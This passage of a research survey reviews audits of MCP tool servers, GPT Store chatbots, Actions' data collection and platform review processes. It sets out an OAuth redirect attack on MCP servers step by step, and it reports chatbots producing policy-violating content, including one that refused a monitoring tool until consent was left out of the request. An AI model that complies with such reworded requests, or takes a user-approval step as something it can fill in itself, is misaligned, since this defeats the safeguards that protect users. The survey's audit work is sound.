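The recall figure is also too high for the full collection. Half of the 400 hand-checked tools were ones the detector had flagged, whereas in the full collection unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. The reviewers found five inconsistent tools among the 200 unflagged ones (2.5%). If that share holds for all 15,123 unflagged tools with a description, the detector missed about 380, and its recall was closer to 83%. Adding those missed tools and removing the 4% of flags that were false alarms would make about 13% of the tools with descriptions inconsistent. This estimate rests on only five cases, but it suggests that the published share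 of inconsistent tools is more likely too low than too high.

Other scanners flagged far fewer of the same 197 inconsistent tools. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, flagged 50, and MCP-Shield flagged 21. Both look mainly for other dangers, so the comparison isn't fair. Still, a directory that relied on either one would accept most of these tools.

### Ten tools in one session

Suppose a session gives the model ten tools, and each independently has a 9.93% chance of being inconsistent. The chance that all ten are consistent is (1 − 0.0993)¹⁰, or about 35%, so the session has about a 65% chance of including at least one inconsistent tool.

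This would be right for ten tools drawn at random from the whole collection, but people add tools by connecting servers, and each server's tools usually have the same author.

A user's risk of connecting a server with an inconsistent tool depends on how those tools are distributed across servers, as well as on the rate per tool. Suppose 100 servers have ten tools each, and 100 of the 1,000 tools are inconsistent, a rate of 10%. If the inconsistent tools are scattered at random, about 65 of the servers will have at least one, so a user who connects one server at random has about a 65% risk. If they are all in ten servers, the risk is 10%.

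Shi and colleagues found at least one inconsistent tool in 775 of 2,214 servers (35%). The 183 servers (8.27%) with three or more held 60.3% of all the inconsistent tools, an average of more than six each.

The average server in the study had eight to nine tools, so a session with ten tools may well involve a single server. For a server picked at random from the collection, the risk of getting at least one inconsistent tool is 35%, not 65%. With two such servers, it is about 58%. In 2025, Guo and colleagues examined 341 client programs and found that 80.9% supported only one server at a time.

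Even the 35% figure is rough, because a server with thirty tools has more chances to contain a mistake than a server with three, and people don't pick servers at random. The model may also never call the tool that contains the mistake.

Anyone who connects one of the 183 servers gets at least three inconsistent tools. Because the cases are clustered this way, a directory could eliminate three-fifths of them by having those servers fixed or removed. The mistakes within a server also tend to be alike. In servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools had the server's most common subtype. Shi and colleagues suggest that publishers repeat their habits and templates from tool to tool, so one correction might often fix several descriptions.

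### Remote servers that anyone can call

A remote server that doesn't authenticate its callers will run its tools for anyone who connects. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They found 28,715 addresses, sent each one the message that opens an MCP session, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

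Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools with no authentication. Another 2,312 required a fixed key or token, and 2,428 used OAuth, the sign-in standard that MCP adopts.

An open server does not necessarily break a rule. MCP makes the sign-in system optional, and a server that offers public train times does not need one. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most appeared to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but they do not give the sample size. Such servers can be short-lived. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) cites an audit of 414 internet-facing servers in which 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

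One server in the sample let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. A company had meant the server for internal use and had forgotten to protect it. The 40.55% figure counts this server and an abandoned demonstration equally, so it is a poor measure of danger. It does show that many publishers put a server online before setting up a login, or never set one up.

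Zhou and colleagues then tested sign-in on 119 servers and found at least one flaw in every one. That result covers only the servers that remained after several rounds of selection. They started with the 2,428 OAuth servers and kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar program register with the sign-in service and receive an identity automatically. Without it, the researchers would have had to register with each service by hand. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no login, and 573 that they could not test, including 316 behind strict corporate access controls. They also excluded seven that skipped the step in which the user approves the access, which left 119.

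Their testing tool raised 379 alerts. The researchers checked each one and rejected 54, so the tool's precision was 85.75%, and they found one flaw that it had missed. The false alarms therefore do not inflate the published total of 325 flaws. (The counts for the individual flaws add up to 335, so there is a small slip somewhere.)

In 114 of the 119 servers, anyone could register a program with any return address. This was the most common flaw, and an attacker can exploit it.

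1. The attacker registers a program and gives an address on the attacker's own machine as the place to send sign-in codes.
2. The attacker sends the victim a sign-in link for that program.
3. The victim signs in on the genuine page and approves the request.
4. The sign-in service sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for an access token and can use the server as the victim.

PKCE, the protection against stolen codes, does not stop this attack because the attacker's own program started the sign-in and already has the secret. Seven of the team's nine entries in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities, came from this flaw.

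But only servers with dynamic registration can have this flaw, and the researchers tested no others. They also could not test servers behind corporate controls, which were probably among the better protected. The finding that every server had a flaw covers servers that let strangers register and that outsiders could log in to, and it may not hold for the other 2,300 or so.

The study also reports some flaws that do not breach a mandatory rule. Zhou and colleagues ask MCP's maintainers to change two requirements from SHOULD to MUST, limits on return addresses and PKCE enforcement by the sign-in service, so they read the specification as only recommending both. The sign-in services of 81 servers accepted requests with PKCE missing or weakened. MCP does require clients to refuse a service without PKCE, but that rule does not prevent these attacks, because the attacker writes the sign-in link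 and can leave PKCE out.

### Applications that run tools without asking

NextChat and ChatMCP, which handle approval very differently, are two of the 1,723 host applications that Majeed and colleagues collected from GitHub. Their 46 searches returned 21,355 repositories (a repository is a project's folder of code and documents). They removed very small repositories and those with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, which left 6,994. GPT-5 then sorted these into host applications, servers, software kits and other categories. In a trial, its classifications had matched hand labels in 65 of 68 cases.

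A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, read up to 20 relevant files from each application and reported which controls the application had. People settled most of the cases it marked "unsure". Its answers were right 98.3% of the time on 50 applications the team had labelled by hand, and 96.5% in a later check of 30 more.

| Control | What it does | Applications that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Records connections or tool calls | 1,557 of 1,714 (90.8%) |
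| Allowed list | Lets the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance | 1,325 of 1,717 (77.2%) |
| Blocking approval | Holds a tool call until the user allows or denies it | 638 of 1,714 (37.2%) |

A fifth of the applications had neither an allowed list nor an approval step. Most of these kept logs where a user could see which messages the mail tool had deleted.

The 37.2% is a share of programs, not users, so a hobby project with ten stars counts as much as a product with a million users. Not all of the programs are meant for ordinary users. Developer tools make up 21.6%, and another 9.7% are infrastructure such as proxies, which pass messages between other programs. A proxy without an approval dialog may be used by an application that has one. The researchers looked for an approval step in the code, but a user may have to switch it on.

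In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how 41 popular open-source programs with MCP support handle an ordinary tool call by default. The programs were 25 applications and 16 kits for building agents. Of the 41, 32 had no approval step (16 applications and all 16 kits), and only seven prompted the user for approval before ordinary calls.

Yao and colleagues then paired each application with a sample of destructive tools from the official MCP registry and checked whether anything would stop the call. For the 25 open-source applications, nothing would have stopped it in 60.7% of the pairs. When they added seven closed-source products, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share fell to 47.5%, about what it would be if all seven always stopped such calls. The best-known commercial products therefore seem stricter than the open-source ones, although the researchers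 had to rely on vendors' documentation for the commercial products.

A tool can also ask for confirmation itself, but Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of the destructive tools in the registry don't (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Language models did most of the classification behind this estimate. Two people checked how the models had graded the confirmation in 60 tools and agreed on 58.

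Some publishers deliberately leave asking for confirmation to the host application. The publisher of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Other publishers ask the user only if the host application can show the question. One database server asks before deleting a whole database, but deletes it without asking if the host application can't show the question. Cline and LibreChat, two of the applications in the study, don't show such questions by default and don't ask for confirmation themselves. A user who connected that server to either one could lose a database without seeing a confirmation dialog, even though the publisher had written a confirmation step.

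Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask for confirmation by default before a destructive action. Of these, 130 can still run when the host application cannot relay the question to the user. Thirty proceed without confirmation, and the other 100 accept a confirmation value that the model can fill in itself.

The host application's default makes the biggest difference. If every application asked for approval before each call unless the tool's label declared it read-only or non-destructive, the share of pairs with no approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Users would also have to answer more questions about harmless tools. Among tools that the researchers' program had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

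The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools labelled as safe, like the invented "clean_up_inbox". Yao and colleagues put the figure at 10.6% or more across all 41 programs after including tools that their first search missed. Few studies measure false labels, and missing labels are far easier to count. In a random sample from the official registry, Afsar found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no labels. Every publisher in the sample had labelled either all of a server's tools or none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), a census of 98,291 tools, found that only 3.1% had a label declaring a destructive operation. The researchers did not call any of the tools, so they could not tell how many of the others should have had that label.

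### Rules that the official software kits do not enforce

Majeed and colleagues found that 81.1% of host applications use one of MCP's official software kits, libraries of ready-made code for sending and checking messages. If a kit does not check that a rule is followed, products built on it will not either, unless their developers add the check.

In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the Python and TypeScript kits with the November 2025 revision of the specification. Rules about the form of a message, such as which fields it must contain, are in a machine-readable schema, so a program could compare them with the checks in the kit. Rules about behaviour exist only as sentences with words like MUST, so the team had GPT-5.5 read the relevant code three times and took the majority answer. They then tried to confirm each suspected gap, usually by sending the kit a message that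 broke the rule and seeing whether the kit accepted it.

This last step ruled out most of the gaps the model had flagged. Sun and colleagues found that 27 of the 44 flagged gaps in the rules about form were real, but only five of the 39 in the rules about behaviour were. The kits' developers reproduced and confirmed the remaining gaps.

| Rule that the kit did not enforce | Python gaps | TypeScript gaps |
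|---|---|---|
| Web and resource addresses must be well formed | 3 | 12 |
| Templates for addresses must be well formed | 2 | 2 |
| Required fields must be present | 1 | 2 |
| Numbers must stay within their range | 3 | 0 |
| Encoded data must be valid | 2 | 0 |
| Certain actions require a check beforehand | 1 | 1 |
| A party must respect which features the other supports | 1 | 1 |
| A mandatory limit on authorization applies | 0 | 1 |
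| Total | 13 | 19 |

Sun and colleagues are withholding most of the details until the developers have fixed the gaps. Many of the gaps seem minor. For example, the Python kit accepts 1001 for a setting that must be between 0 and 1. A malformed web address does no harm until a program opens or displays it.

One of Sun and colleagues' examples bears more directly on user safety. A server MUST NOT send the user a question in a form that the host application doesn't support. The code they examined checks only whether the application supports questions at all. If a server used the wrong form to ask for confirmation, the user might never see the question.

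MCP has an official conformance test suite, and both kits passed all 42 checks that applied to them. The suite found none of the 32 gaps, mainly because it sends valid messages and tests whether the replies are correct. There could well be more gaps, since the team found code to examine for only about 70% of the 485 rules about behaviour.

Sun and colleagues tested whether software built on the kits had inherited the gaps by sending malformed messages to 32 public servers from companies such as Adobe, Google and Microsoft. They wrote the messages without a kit because a kit's checks could have blocked them from being sent. All 32 servers accepted a malformed website address and a malformed icon address in the opening handshake, which MCP has since dropped.

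A third message requested a resource, such as a file or a record, using a malformed identifier. Of the 21 servers that offered resources, 15 rejected the identifier, five looked for the resource and reported that it did not exist, and one accepted the request. All of the servers had therefore inherited the gaps in fields that have little effect, but most of the companies checked input that the server has to act on. Thirty-two servers, many of them from large companies, are not a fair sample of publishers. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a missing check comes from the kit or the server, a weakness that Sun and colleagues note in other tests of this kind.

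### Intent, harm and reviewed directories

Shi and colleagues avoid attributing intent because code does not show it. The trading tool that skips its promised confirmation would have the same code whether its publisher had lied, forgotten the step or planned to add it later. Their results suggest carelessness more than fraud, because the most common mismatch was an advertised function that did not exist, and a dishonest publisher has more reason to hide a function. But one dishonest publisher could do more damage than many careless ones while adding little to the number of mismatches.

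None of these studies followed users, so they do not show how many people lost money, mail or privacy. Shi and colleagues read code without running the tools against live services. Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone else's data. They showed that a stranger could read the customer records, but did not show that anyone had. Weighting each flaw by the number of people exposed to it would help, but usage figures are scarce. Tounoussi and colleagues collected 9,200 entries from configuration files in which projects list the servers they connect to, but they caution that a project may list a server without using it.

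It is also unclear whether reviewed directories do better than open repositories. Shi and colleagues pooled servers from six marketplaces and did not report a rate for each. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of how servers handle files, compares registries. Its researchers catalogued 21,097 listings from nine registries, but only 7,222 reached the measurement stage, and one registry, PulseMCP, supplied 84% of the servers that started.

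Afsar reports that 41.5% of the tools in a hand-picked set of 24 well-known servers had no labels, compared with 58.8% in the random draw. This is only weak evidence of how reviewed servers would compare, because the 24 were chosen for being popular or serving as reference examples, not for passing a safety review. The Claude directory should have even fewer unlabeled tools, because Anthropic rejects submissions with missing labels. These studies do not test whether the labels there are more often accurate.

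It is also getting harder for outsiders to check. In August 2026, the official registry listed 12,004 servers that exist only as remote services and 10,530 that users install, whereas in July the remote-only group was the smaller one. Unless the publisher of a remote service releases its code, a researcher can only call its tools and observe the results, and many services require an account for that. OpenAI and Anthropic could make the comparison themselves, because they already collect working test logins from publishers whose servers need one.

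## Measurements of custom chatbots in the GPT Store

OpenAI has far more control over the GPT Store than anyone has over MCP. It writes the rules, supplies the model, hosts each chatbot's instructions and can delete a listing at any time. The only part it cannot inspect is the code behind "Actions", the links through which some custom chatbots send data to an outside service. Researchers still found many chatbots that broke OpenAI's rules, at least as the researchers read them, and a short script could have checked for some of these violations. This suggests that central control alone does not secure compliance. The results do not show whether the GPT Store did better or worse than MCP servers, because the two groups of studies tested different rules.

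### Five requests to each chatbot

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested custom chatbots against three of OpenAI's usage policies. They searched the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend" and "homework" and collected 821 chatbots. They dropped 19 that had no description and 20 on which the test failed to finish, leaving 782.

1. GPT-4o read a chatbot's title and description and wrote five direct requests to suit it, each asking for something that might break the policy. One example asks how to build software that tracks what another person does online when that person has not agreed to it.
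2. A program typed the requests into the ChatGPT website, because OpenAI offered no API for custom chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that this broke OpenAI's terms of service.
3. GPT-4o then judged each answer against a longer version of the policy, which the researchers had written.
4. If any of the five answers broke the policy, the chatbot counted as non-compliant.

| Chatbots | Search words | OpenAI's rule | Non-compliant |
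|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic | girlfriend, boyfriend, romantic, relationship, sex | No GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship" | 98.0% |
| Academic | academic, homework, assignment, exam, research | No misuse of the platform for academic dishonesty | About two-thirds |
| Cybersecurity | hacker, hacking, cybersecurity, code, coding | No compromising the privacy of others | 7.4% |

Of the 782 chatbots, 459 (58.7%) failed. This rate covers only chatbots that these searches bring up, and the rate for the whole store could be very different. Shen, Shen and colleagues collected 755,297 GPTs over eight months for *GPTracker* (2025) and identified 2,051 (0.27%) as misused, using a language model's scores and human review. They probably missed some, since they collected only 28,464 conversations. Rodriguez and colleagues, by contrast, searched where violations were likely.

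The figure is also higher because a chatbot fails if it gives even one bad answer. If every answer had an independent 16% chance of breaking a policy, 58% of chatbots would fail (1 − 0.84⁵). The rule is a reasonable way to test whether a chatbot can produce forbidden content, but it does not measure how often users receive any. However, Rodriguez and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, because real users hold longer conversations and sometimes disguise what they want.

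The researchers also prepared requests disguised as fiction or role-play but left them out of the main test, partly because three human judges could not agree on whether the answers broke the policy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement was 0.826 for direct requests and 0.126 for disguised ones.

GPT-4o's verdicts matched a person's in 39 of 40 hand-labelled exchanges (97.5%). Because a chatbot can fail on any of five answers, a judge that wrongly failed 2.5% of acceptable answers would fail about 12% of chatbots that had done nothing wrong. GPT-4o seems to have done better than that on the cybersecurity chatbots, since it failed only 7.4% of them in total.

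### Failures that came from the underlying model

To find out how much of this the developers had caused, Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-4 and then GPT-4o. They managed to repeat 688 of the 782 sets of requests. Custom chatbots had failed on 382 of these, and plain GPT-4 failed on 348 of those (91%) and passed on the other 34. It also failed on 14 sets that the custom chatbots had passed. The results for GPT-4o were almost the same.

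One of the most popular academic chatbots was described only as a tool for searching and summarising documents, but it wrote a complete university essay when asked, which was a violation. The developer may never have thought about essays. An instruction to refuse them might have helped, but every other developer would have needed to add one too, whereas OpenAI could have changed the model once.

The comparison works less well for romantic chatbots. The researchers' requests asked for romance, and plain ChatGPT often complied. OpenAI's rule did not forbid this, because it applied to GPTs *dedicated* to romantic companionship. A chatbot that a developer has named and set up as a girlfriend breaks the rule because of its purpose, even if plain ChatGPT would have written the same words. The 91% therefore probably understates the developers' part in this group. Some had clearly gone further than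 the model would have on its own, adding fixed romantic personas and links to outside services that advertised similar chatbots. These violations are also the easiest for OpenAI to find, since a search for "girlfriend" brings them up.

Custom chatbots can also inherit good behaviour from the model. Most of the cybersecurity chatbots refused the researchers' requests, probably with little effort from their developers. The refusals depended on wording, though. One chatbot refused to write a monitoring tool when the request mentioned that the users had not consented, but wrote it when the request left out consent. The search words "code" and "coding" may also have lowered the failure rate by bringing in ordinary programming helpers.

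### Medical chatbots judged by their listings

*Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) searched the store in January 2026 with 171 medical terms and found 6,233 relevant chatbots. It examined 1,500 of them: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the range and 250 from the bottom.

The researchers judged each chatbot's compliance from its listing alone. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, to give each chatbot a risk score between 0 and 1 based on its name, description and suggested opening questions. The score covered four kinds of misuse: health consultation, scams, privacy infringement and illicit activity. A clustering algorithm then split the scores into two groups at 0.45, and the researchers counted the chatbots above that boundary, 49.8% of the sample, as non-compliant.

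An algorithm set to produce two groups will do so whether or not OpenAI would draw the line in the same place. Human reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of the model's verdicts, but they used the same written version of the policy, so their agreement shows only that they and the model applied it similarly.

The four kinds of misuse also overlap. The researchers' text on privacy covers personalised health advice without qualifications or disclaimers, and their text on illicit activity covers unlicensed medical advice. A chatbot that offers to diagnose symptoms could therefore break three rules with one sentence. This may be why about 97% of the non-compliant chatbots had two or three violations.

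More popular chatbots were more often non-compliant, with rates of 54.3% in the top 1,000, 48.0% in the middle group and 33.6% in the bottom group. The top 1,000 make up two-thirds of the sample but only 16% of the 6,233 chatbots. If the rate among the other 5,233 is between the middle and bottom groups' rates, the overall rate is between 37% and 49%.

In a separate test of accuracy, Ogundoyin and colleagues put a diagnostic question from a medical exam to each of the 1,500 chatbots five times. They report only five chatbots that refused, saying they could not give medical advice. Under a strict ban on diagnosis, nearly all would have failed. But answering an exam question is different from diagnosing a patient who asks for help, and OpenAI might not have objected to any of the answers.

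One developer had published 690 of the 6,233 medical chatbots (11%), and the 20 most productive developers had published 1,620 (26%). Another 3,346 came from people who had published only one. Use was even more concentrated. Fifteen chatbots had recorded 100,000 conversations or more each, while over 5,300 had recorded about 100 or fewer. A reviewer at OpenAI could have examined those 15 in a day or two, and reviewing the accounts of the 20 most productive developers would have covered about a quarter of the medical chatbots.

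Only 170 of the medical chatbots had Actions. OpenAI requires each Action to have a privacy policy, and the researchers tried to open them.

| What the researchers found | Chatbots |
|---|---|
| An accessible privacy policy | 73 |
| No outside domain listed | 62 |
| A broken link | 13 |
| A disabled service | 11 |
| An official website in place of a policy | 8 |
| A domain name that did not work | 3 |

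Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that 57% of the chatbots lacked an adequate policy. That figure includes 62 that listed no outside domain and may not have been sending data anywhere. Of the 108 that did list one, 73 (68%) had an accessible policy. Seven chatbots linked to a policy that had nothing to do with them. About a third of the chatbots with a listed domain had a link that a script could have flagged as dead or misdirected. One developer was responsible for 35 of the chatbots that failed this part of the study and another for 10, so contacting those two developers might have fixed many of the failures.

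### The data that Actions asked for

Actions are important despite their small number, because they take data out of OpenAI's control. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) found 4,592 different Actions in 119,274 GPTs. The researchers gathered these GPTs in May 2024, mostly through unofficial catalogues, so the results describe the store in its first few months.

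Like an MCP tool, every Action has a specification that describes its inputs in ordinary language, which the researchers could read without running the Action. They used GPT-4o to sort about 40,000 of these descriptions into 145 types of data. For instance, "name of the municipality to search for" had to be classified as a city. In a check of 2,013 descriptions, about 92% were classified correctly.

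OpenAI explicitly banned the collection of passwords and API keys (the codes that programs use to sign in to a service), but roughly 500 of the chatbots with Actions (9.1%) had an Action that asked for security credentials. Most of these asked for API keys, and about 40 (0.7% of the chatbots with Actions) asked for passwords. A task manager called Cax TaskPal asked the researchers for a username and password and said it needed them for OAuth, which is designed to let users grant an app access without giving it their passwords.

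This is the strongest evidence of weak enforcement in the GPT Store. The rule named the forbidden data, and the requests for it were in specifications that OpenAI loaded into its model. Searching them for the word "password" would have taken very little work. The specifications don't show how many users entered a password, but a platform operator doesn't need to wait for users to do so before enforcing the rule. OpenAI's current plugin rules keep the ban on passwords, and its reviewers now check a tool's inputs before listing it.

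Wu and colleagues also used a language model to compare the data each Action collected with its developer's privacy policy. The model picked out the policy's sentences about data collection and checked each type of data against them. If the policy mentioned only names and mailing addresses and the Action asked for an email address, the model marked the email address as omitted. A clear or vague mention counted as consistent. Only 5.8% of Actions were consistent for every type of data they collected, although nearly half were consistent for more than half of the types.

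The 5.8% figure is probably too low. In a hand check of 625 items, the method had an accuracy of 87.44%, a precision of 86.57% and a recall of 98.77%. If all three figures describe the same items, about three-quarters of the items really were undisclosed or wrongly disclosed, but the method also wrongly flagged nearly half of those that were properly disclosed. A common mistake was to miss that a policy covering "all user input" also covers a search query. One false flag was enough for an Action to be counted as inconsistent, and half of all Actions collected five or more items.

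The researchers could download a privacy policy for 94% of Actions, so nearly all would have passed a check that the link worked. But many of the documents were useless. Among Actions whose policy appeared at least four times, a third used the policy of another service, such as GitHub or Google, and 27% had an empty page. About 5% linked to OpenAI's own privacy policy.

Much of this looks like inexperience. Nearly 2% of the chatbots with Actions contained an Action called "OpenAI Profile", a sample from OpenAI's setup page that the developers had apparently forgotten to remove. Other cases look more deliberate. A recipe chatbot called Healthy Chef had one Action that received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, and a second, from an advertising company, that received the user's whole question, including details about their health. ChatGPT did not show users which Actions a chatbot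 contained, and OpenAI did not require a policy for the chatbot as a whole. Even a careful user therefore could not have known to read the advertiser's policy.

*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,286 GPTs and the 44,102 inputs they send to outside services. Rodriguez and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the study, report that it found that privacy policies very often fail to properly disclose the personal data these services collect.

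### How OpenAI reads its own rules

OpenAI's rules for the store were so short that each research team had to expand them before a language model could apply them. Rodriguez and colleagues used university policies to turn the sentence on academic dishonesty into a page of prohibited and permitted activities. OpenAI's sentence prohibits people from misusing the platform, and the researchers' version also prohibits a chatbot from writing an essay on a student's behalf. But a student's request for an essay looks much like a request from a teacher who wants a sample. OpenAI could reasonably say that many of the academic chatbots had broken no rule, but it would be harder to defend the chatbots that presented themselves as girlfriends or the Actions that asked for passwords.

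Rodriguez and colleagues accept that OpenAI makes the final judgement. Ogundoyin and colleagues similarly could not tell whether a disclaimer made medical advice acceptable. They also cite OpenAI's privacy policy as the source for its usage policies, although the two are separate documents.

Removals give some idea of how OpenAI interpreted its rules. For *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) collected 786,036 chatbots from six stores, most of them from the GPT Store. Over five months, 5,462 disappeared, and the researchers thought 132 of these had probably broken a policy. They cite a GPT that OpenAI removed for dispensing medical advice. OpenAI therefore seems to have enforced its rule on medical advice at least once, while leaving up many other chatbots that offered something similar.

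Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later it expressed interest and referred them to a public form for reporting chatbots one at a time, which they considered unworkable for so many. Two weeks later, seven of the chatbots they had reported were gone, including ones for giving teenagers sexual guidance, simulating romantic partners and cheating in academic work. At the rate of disappearance that Hou and colleagues observed, fewer than one of the 459 would have disappeared in two weeks anyway, so the email probably had some effect. It is impossible to tell whether OpenAI reviewed the others and disagreed or never reviewed them. Wu and colleagues also reported their findings to OpenAI but do not mention a reply.

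Cost does not explain the small number of removals very well. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on writing the requests and judging the answers for all 782 chatbots. At the same price, testing all 3 million early GPTs would have cost about $39,000, plus the cost of running the chatbots themselves. The largest expense would have been the people still needed to check the results and hear appeals.

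### The end of custom GPTs

OpenAI is already retiring custom GPTs. It says people with personal accounts can no longer create or publish them, though existing ones still work. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, most Enterprise customers lost the ability to create them on 26 October 2026. OpenAI says workspaces with an approved deferral and those on the US government version can keep their GPTs until 11 February 2027, two months after the standard retirement date. Developers who switch to plugins must pass a review to be listed in the plugin directory.

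The chatbots had changed before that. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could use GPT-4o in custom GPTs through 3 April 2026. Other users had lost it in February. Most of the failures that Rodriguez and colleagues found came from the underlying model, so the failure rate may have risen or fallen considerably since their test, even among chatbots whose developers changed nothing.

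## Tests in which researchers posed as developers

Researchers can learn more about enforcement by applying as developers than by studying a store's listings, because the platform operator has to approve or refuse the application and sometimes gives a reason. Between 2019 and 2026, an academic team, a consumer group and two security companies ran such tests on voice assistants, model providers, MCP registries and a marketplace for agent skills.

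### Voice apps written to break the rules

Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant had outside developers years before ChatGPT did. These developers published small spoken programs, such as quizzes and children's stories, which Amazon called skills and Google called actions. "Voice apps" is a clearer name for both, since "skills" now also means the folders of instructions that AI agents load. The platform operator stored the phrases a user might say to an app, while the code that chose the reply ran on a server under the developer's account. Reviewers could talk to the app but did not read its code, which put them in much the same position as Anthropic's reviewers are with a remote MCP server.

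Both companies required every voice app to pass a review, called certification, before publication. From April 2019 to July 2020, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested this review by submitting apps that each broke one of 55 content or privacy rules (*Dangerous Skills Got Certified*).

| | General apps | Children's apps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted to Amazon | 115 | 119 | 234 |
| Approved by Amazon | 115 (100%) | 119 (100%) | 234 (100%) |
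| Submitted to Google | 201 | 180 | 381 |
| Approved by Google | 104 (52%) | 44 (24%) | 148 (39%) |

The researchers made the violations easy to find. Some apps offered a fact, gave a single reply that broke a rule, and ended. Others told children's stories and asked for personal information in the greeting. One children's app stored its answers under the names "my_name" and "my_lastname". The researchers found full names in its database that Amazon's reviewers, or their testing software, had entered. Amazon approved the app even though it had no privacy policy and the researchers had declared that it collected no personal information.

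Amazon's 100% approval rate includes apps that passed on a second or third attempt. Amazon approved 193 of the 234 apps (82%) the first time and refused 41, citing privacy policies in 32 cases and the user interface in nine. The researchers then changed the refused apps so that the violation appeared only after several sessions, and all of them eventually passed. The 82% is a better guide than the 100% to how a developer who was careless rather than persistent would have fared. Google still refused 233 apps after the researchers tried the same change.

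Amazon relied heavily on developers' own statements. Developers filled in a form with questions such as whether the app collected personal information and whether it was for children under 13. Cheng and colleagues found that Amazon refused an app if its developer admitted a violation but was very likely to pass it if the developer denied any, so the form mainly stopped developers who answered honestly.

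Cheng and colleagues also observed that reviews were short, normally covering fewer than three spoken replies. Suppose an app picks at random from ten replies, one of which breaks a rule. A reviewer who hears three replies will miss the bad one 73% of the time (0.9³), and would need to hear 29 to have a 95% chance of encountering it.

The reviews were inconsistent too. Amazon refused an app called "Surprising Art facts" under its rule against hate speech in any app, refused it again under its rule against hate speech in children's apps, and then approved it with the same content. Google approved one app and refused an identical copy.

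Inconsistent reviews help rule-breakers because they can resubmit rejected apps. If a review wrongly approves a bad app 30% of the time, and each attempt is independent, a developer who submits it five times has an 83% chance of getting it approved at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). A platform operator can remove much of this advantage by treating a resubmission as a continuation of the earlier review and checking accounts with several rejections more closely. Amazon does not seem to have done either. On a single day, it approved 20 apps that the researchers had submitted from one account within ten minutes, each of which broke a different rule.

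Google's lower figure partly reflects how the researchers ran the test. To protect reviewers and users, they made apps with riskier content begin with an announcement that the app contained policy-violating material for testing. Google refused some of these apps because they looked like unfinished tests. Its reviewers may not have noticed the violations in those apps, and a real violator would not have included the announcement. Google's review was still clearly stricter than Amazon's, and it was stricter with children's apps than with general ones.

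Amazon replied that it had added certification checks. Google said it would keep improving its processes, removed a rule-breaking app the researchers found in its store, and paid them a reward for reporting problems. The experiment ended more than six years ago, so its approval rates don't show how either company reviews software now. It is still the largest of these tests and the only one with enough submissions for its percentages to be meaningful.

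### Signing up to build a talking teddy bear

A developer who builds on a model's API doesn't have to pass a directory's review. Before the product exists, the model provider may question the developer only at sign-up. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested sign-up at five companies for its report *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, published in March 2026. It was open about its purpose and registered as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*.

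Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked PIRG only for basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic also asked how PIRG would use its models or whether the product was for minors. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* also reports Anthropic's question. But Green writes in *Teddy Bears With Microphones* that none of the five companies did substantial vetting. Both accounts can be right, because PIRG was still able to build a teddy bear on Anthropic's platform after being asked.

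| Company | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Asked whether the product was for minors | PIRG built a teddy-bear chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | No | Yes |
| Google | 13 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 13 | No | No |
| xAI | 13 | No | No |

Each bear took less than 15 minutes to build, which left hardly any time for a person at any of the three companies to look at what "PIRG AI Toy Inc." was making. The speed is not very surprising, since a chatbot can play a teddy bear when given a paragraph of instructions, and these services are meant to be quick to use.

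Not all three bears broke a rule. The one that used Google's model plainly did, because Google bars developers from using its models in services directed at people under 18 or likely to be used by them. One question at sign-up would have given Google grounds to refuse the bear, if PIRG had answered truthfully. OpenAI lets several toymakers use its models and has said that those companies are responsible for keeping minors safe. Anthropic also allows products for minors, but a spokesperson told NBC News that developers must use age-appropriate guardrails and tell users that AI powers the product.

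The test shows that a developer can start building for children on OpenAI's and Anthropic's platforms before anyone checks for safeguards, but it does not show that either company would tolerate a finished toy without them.

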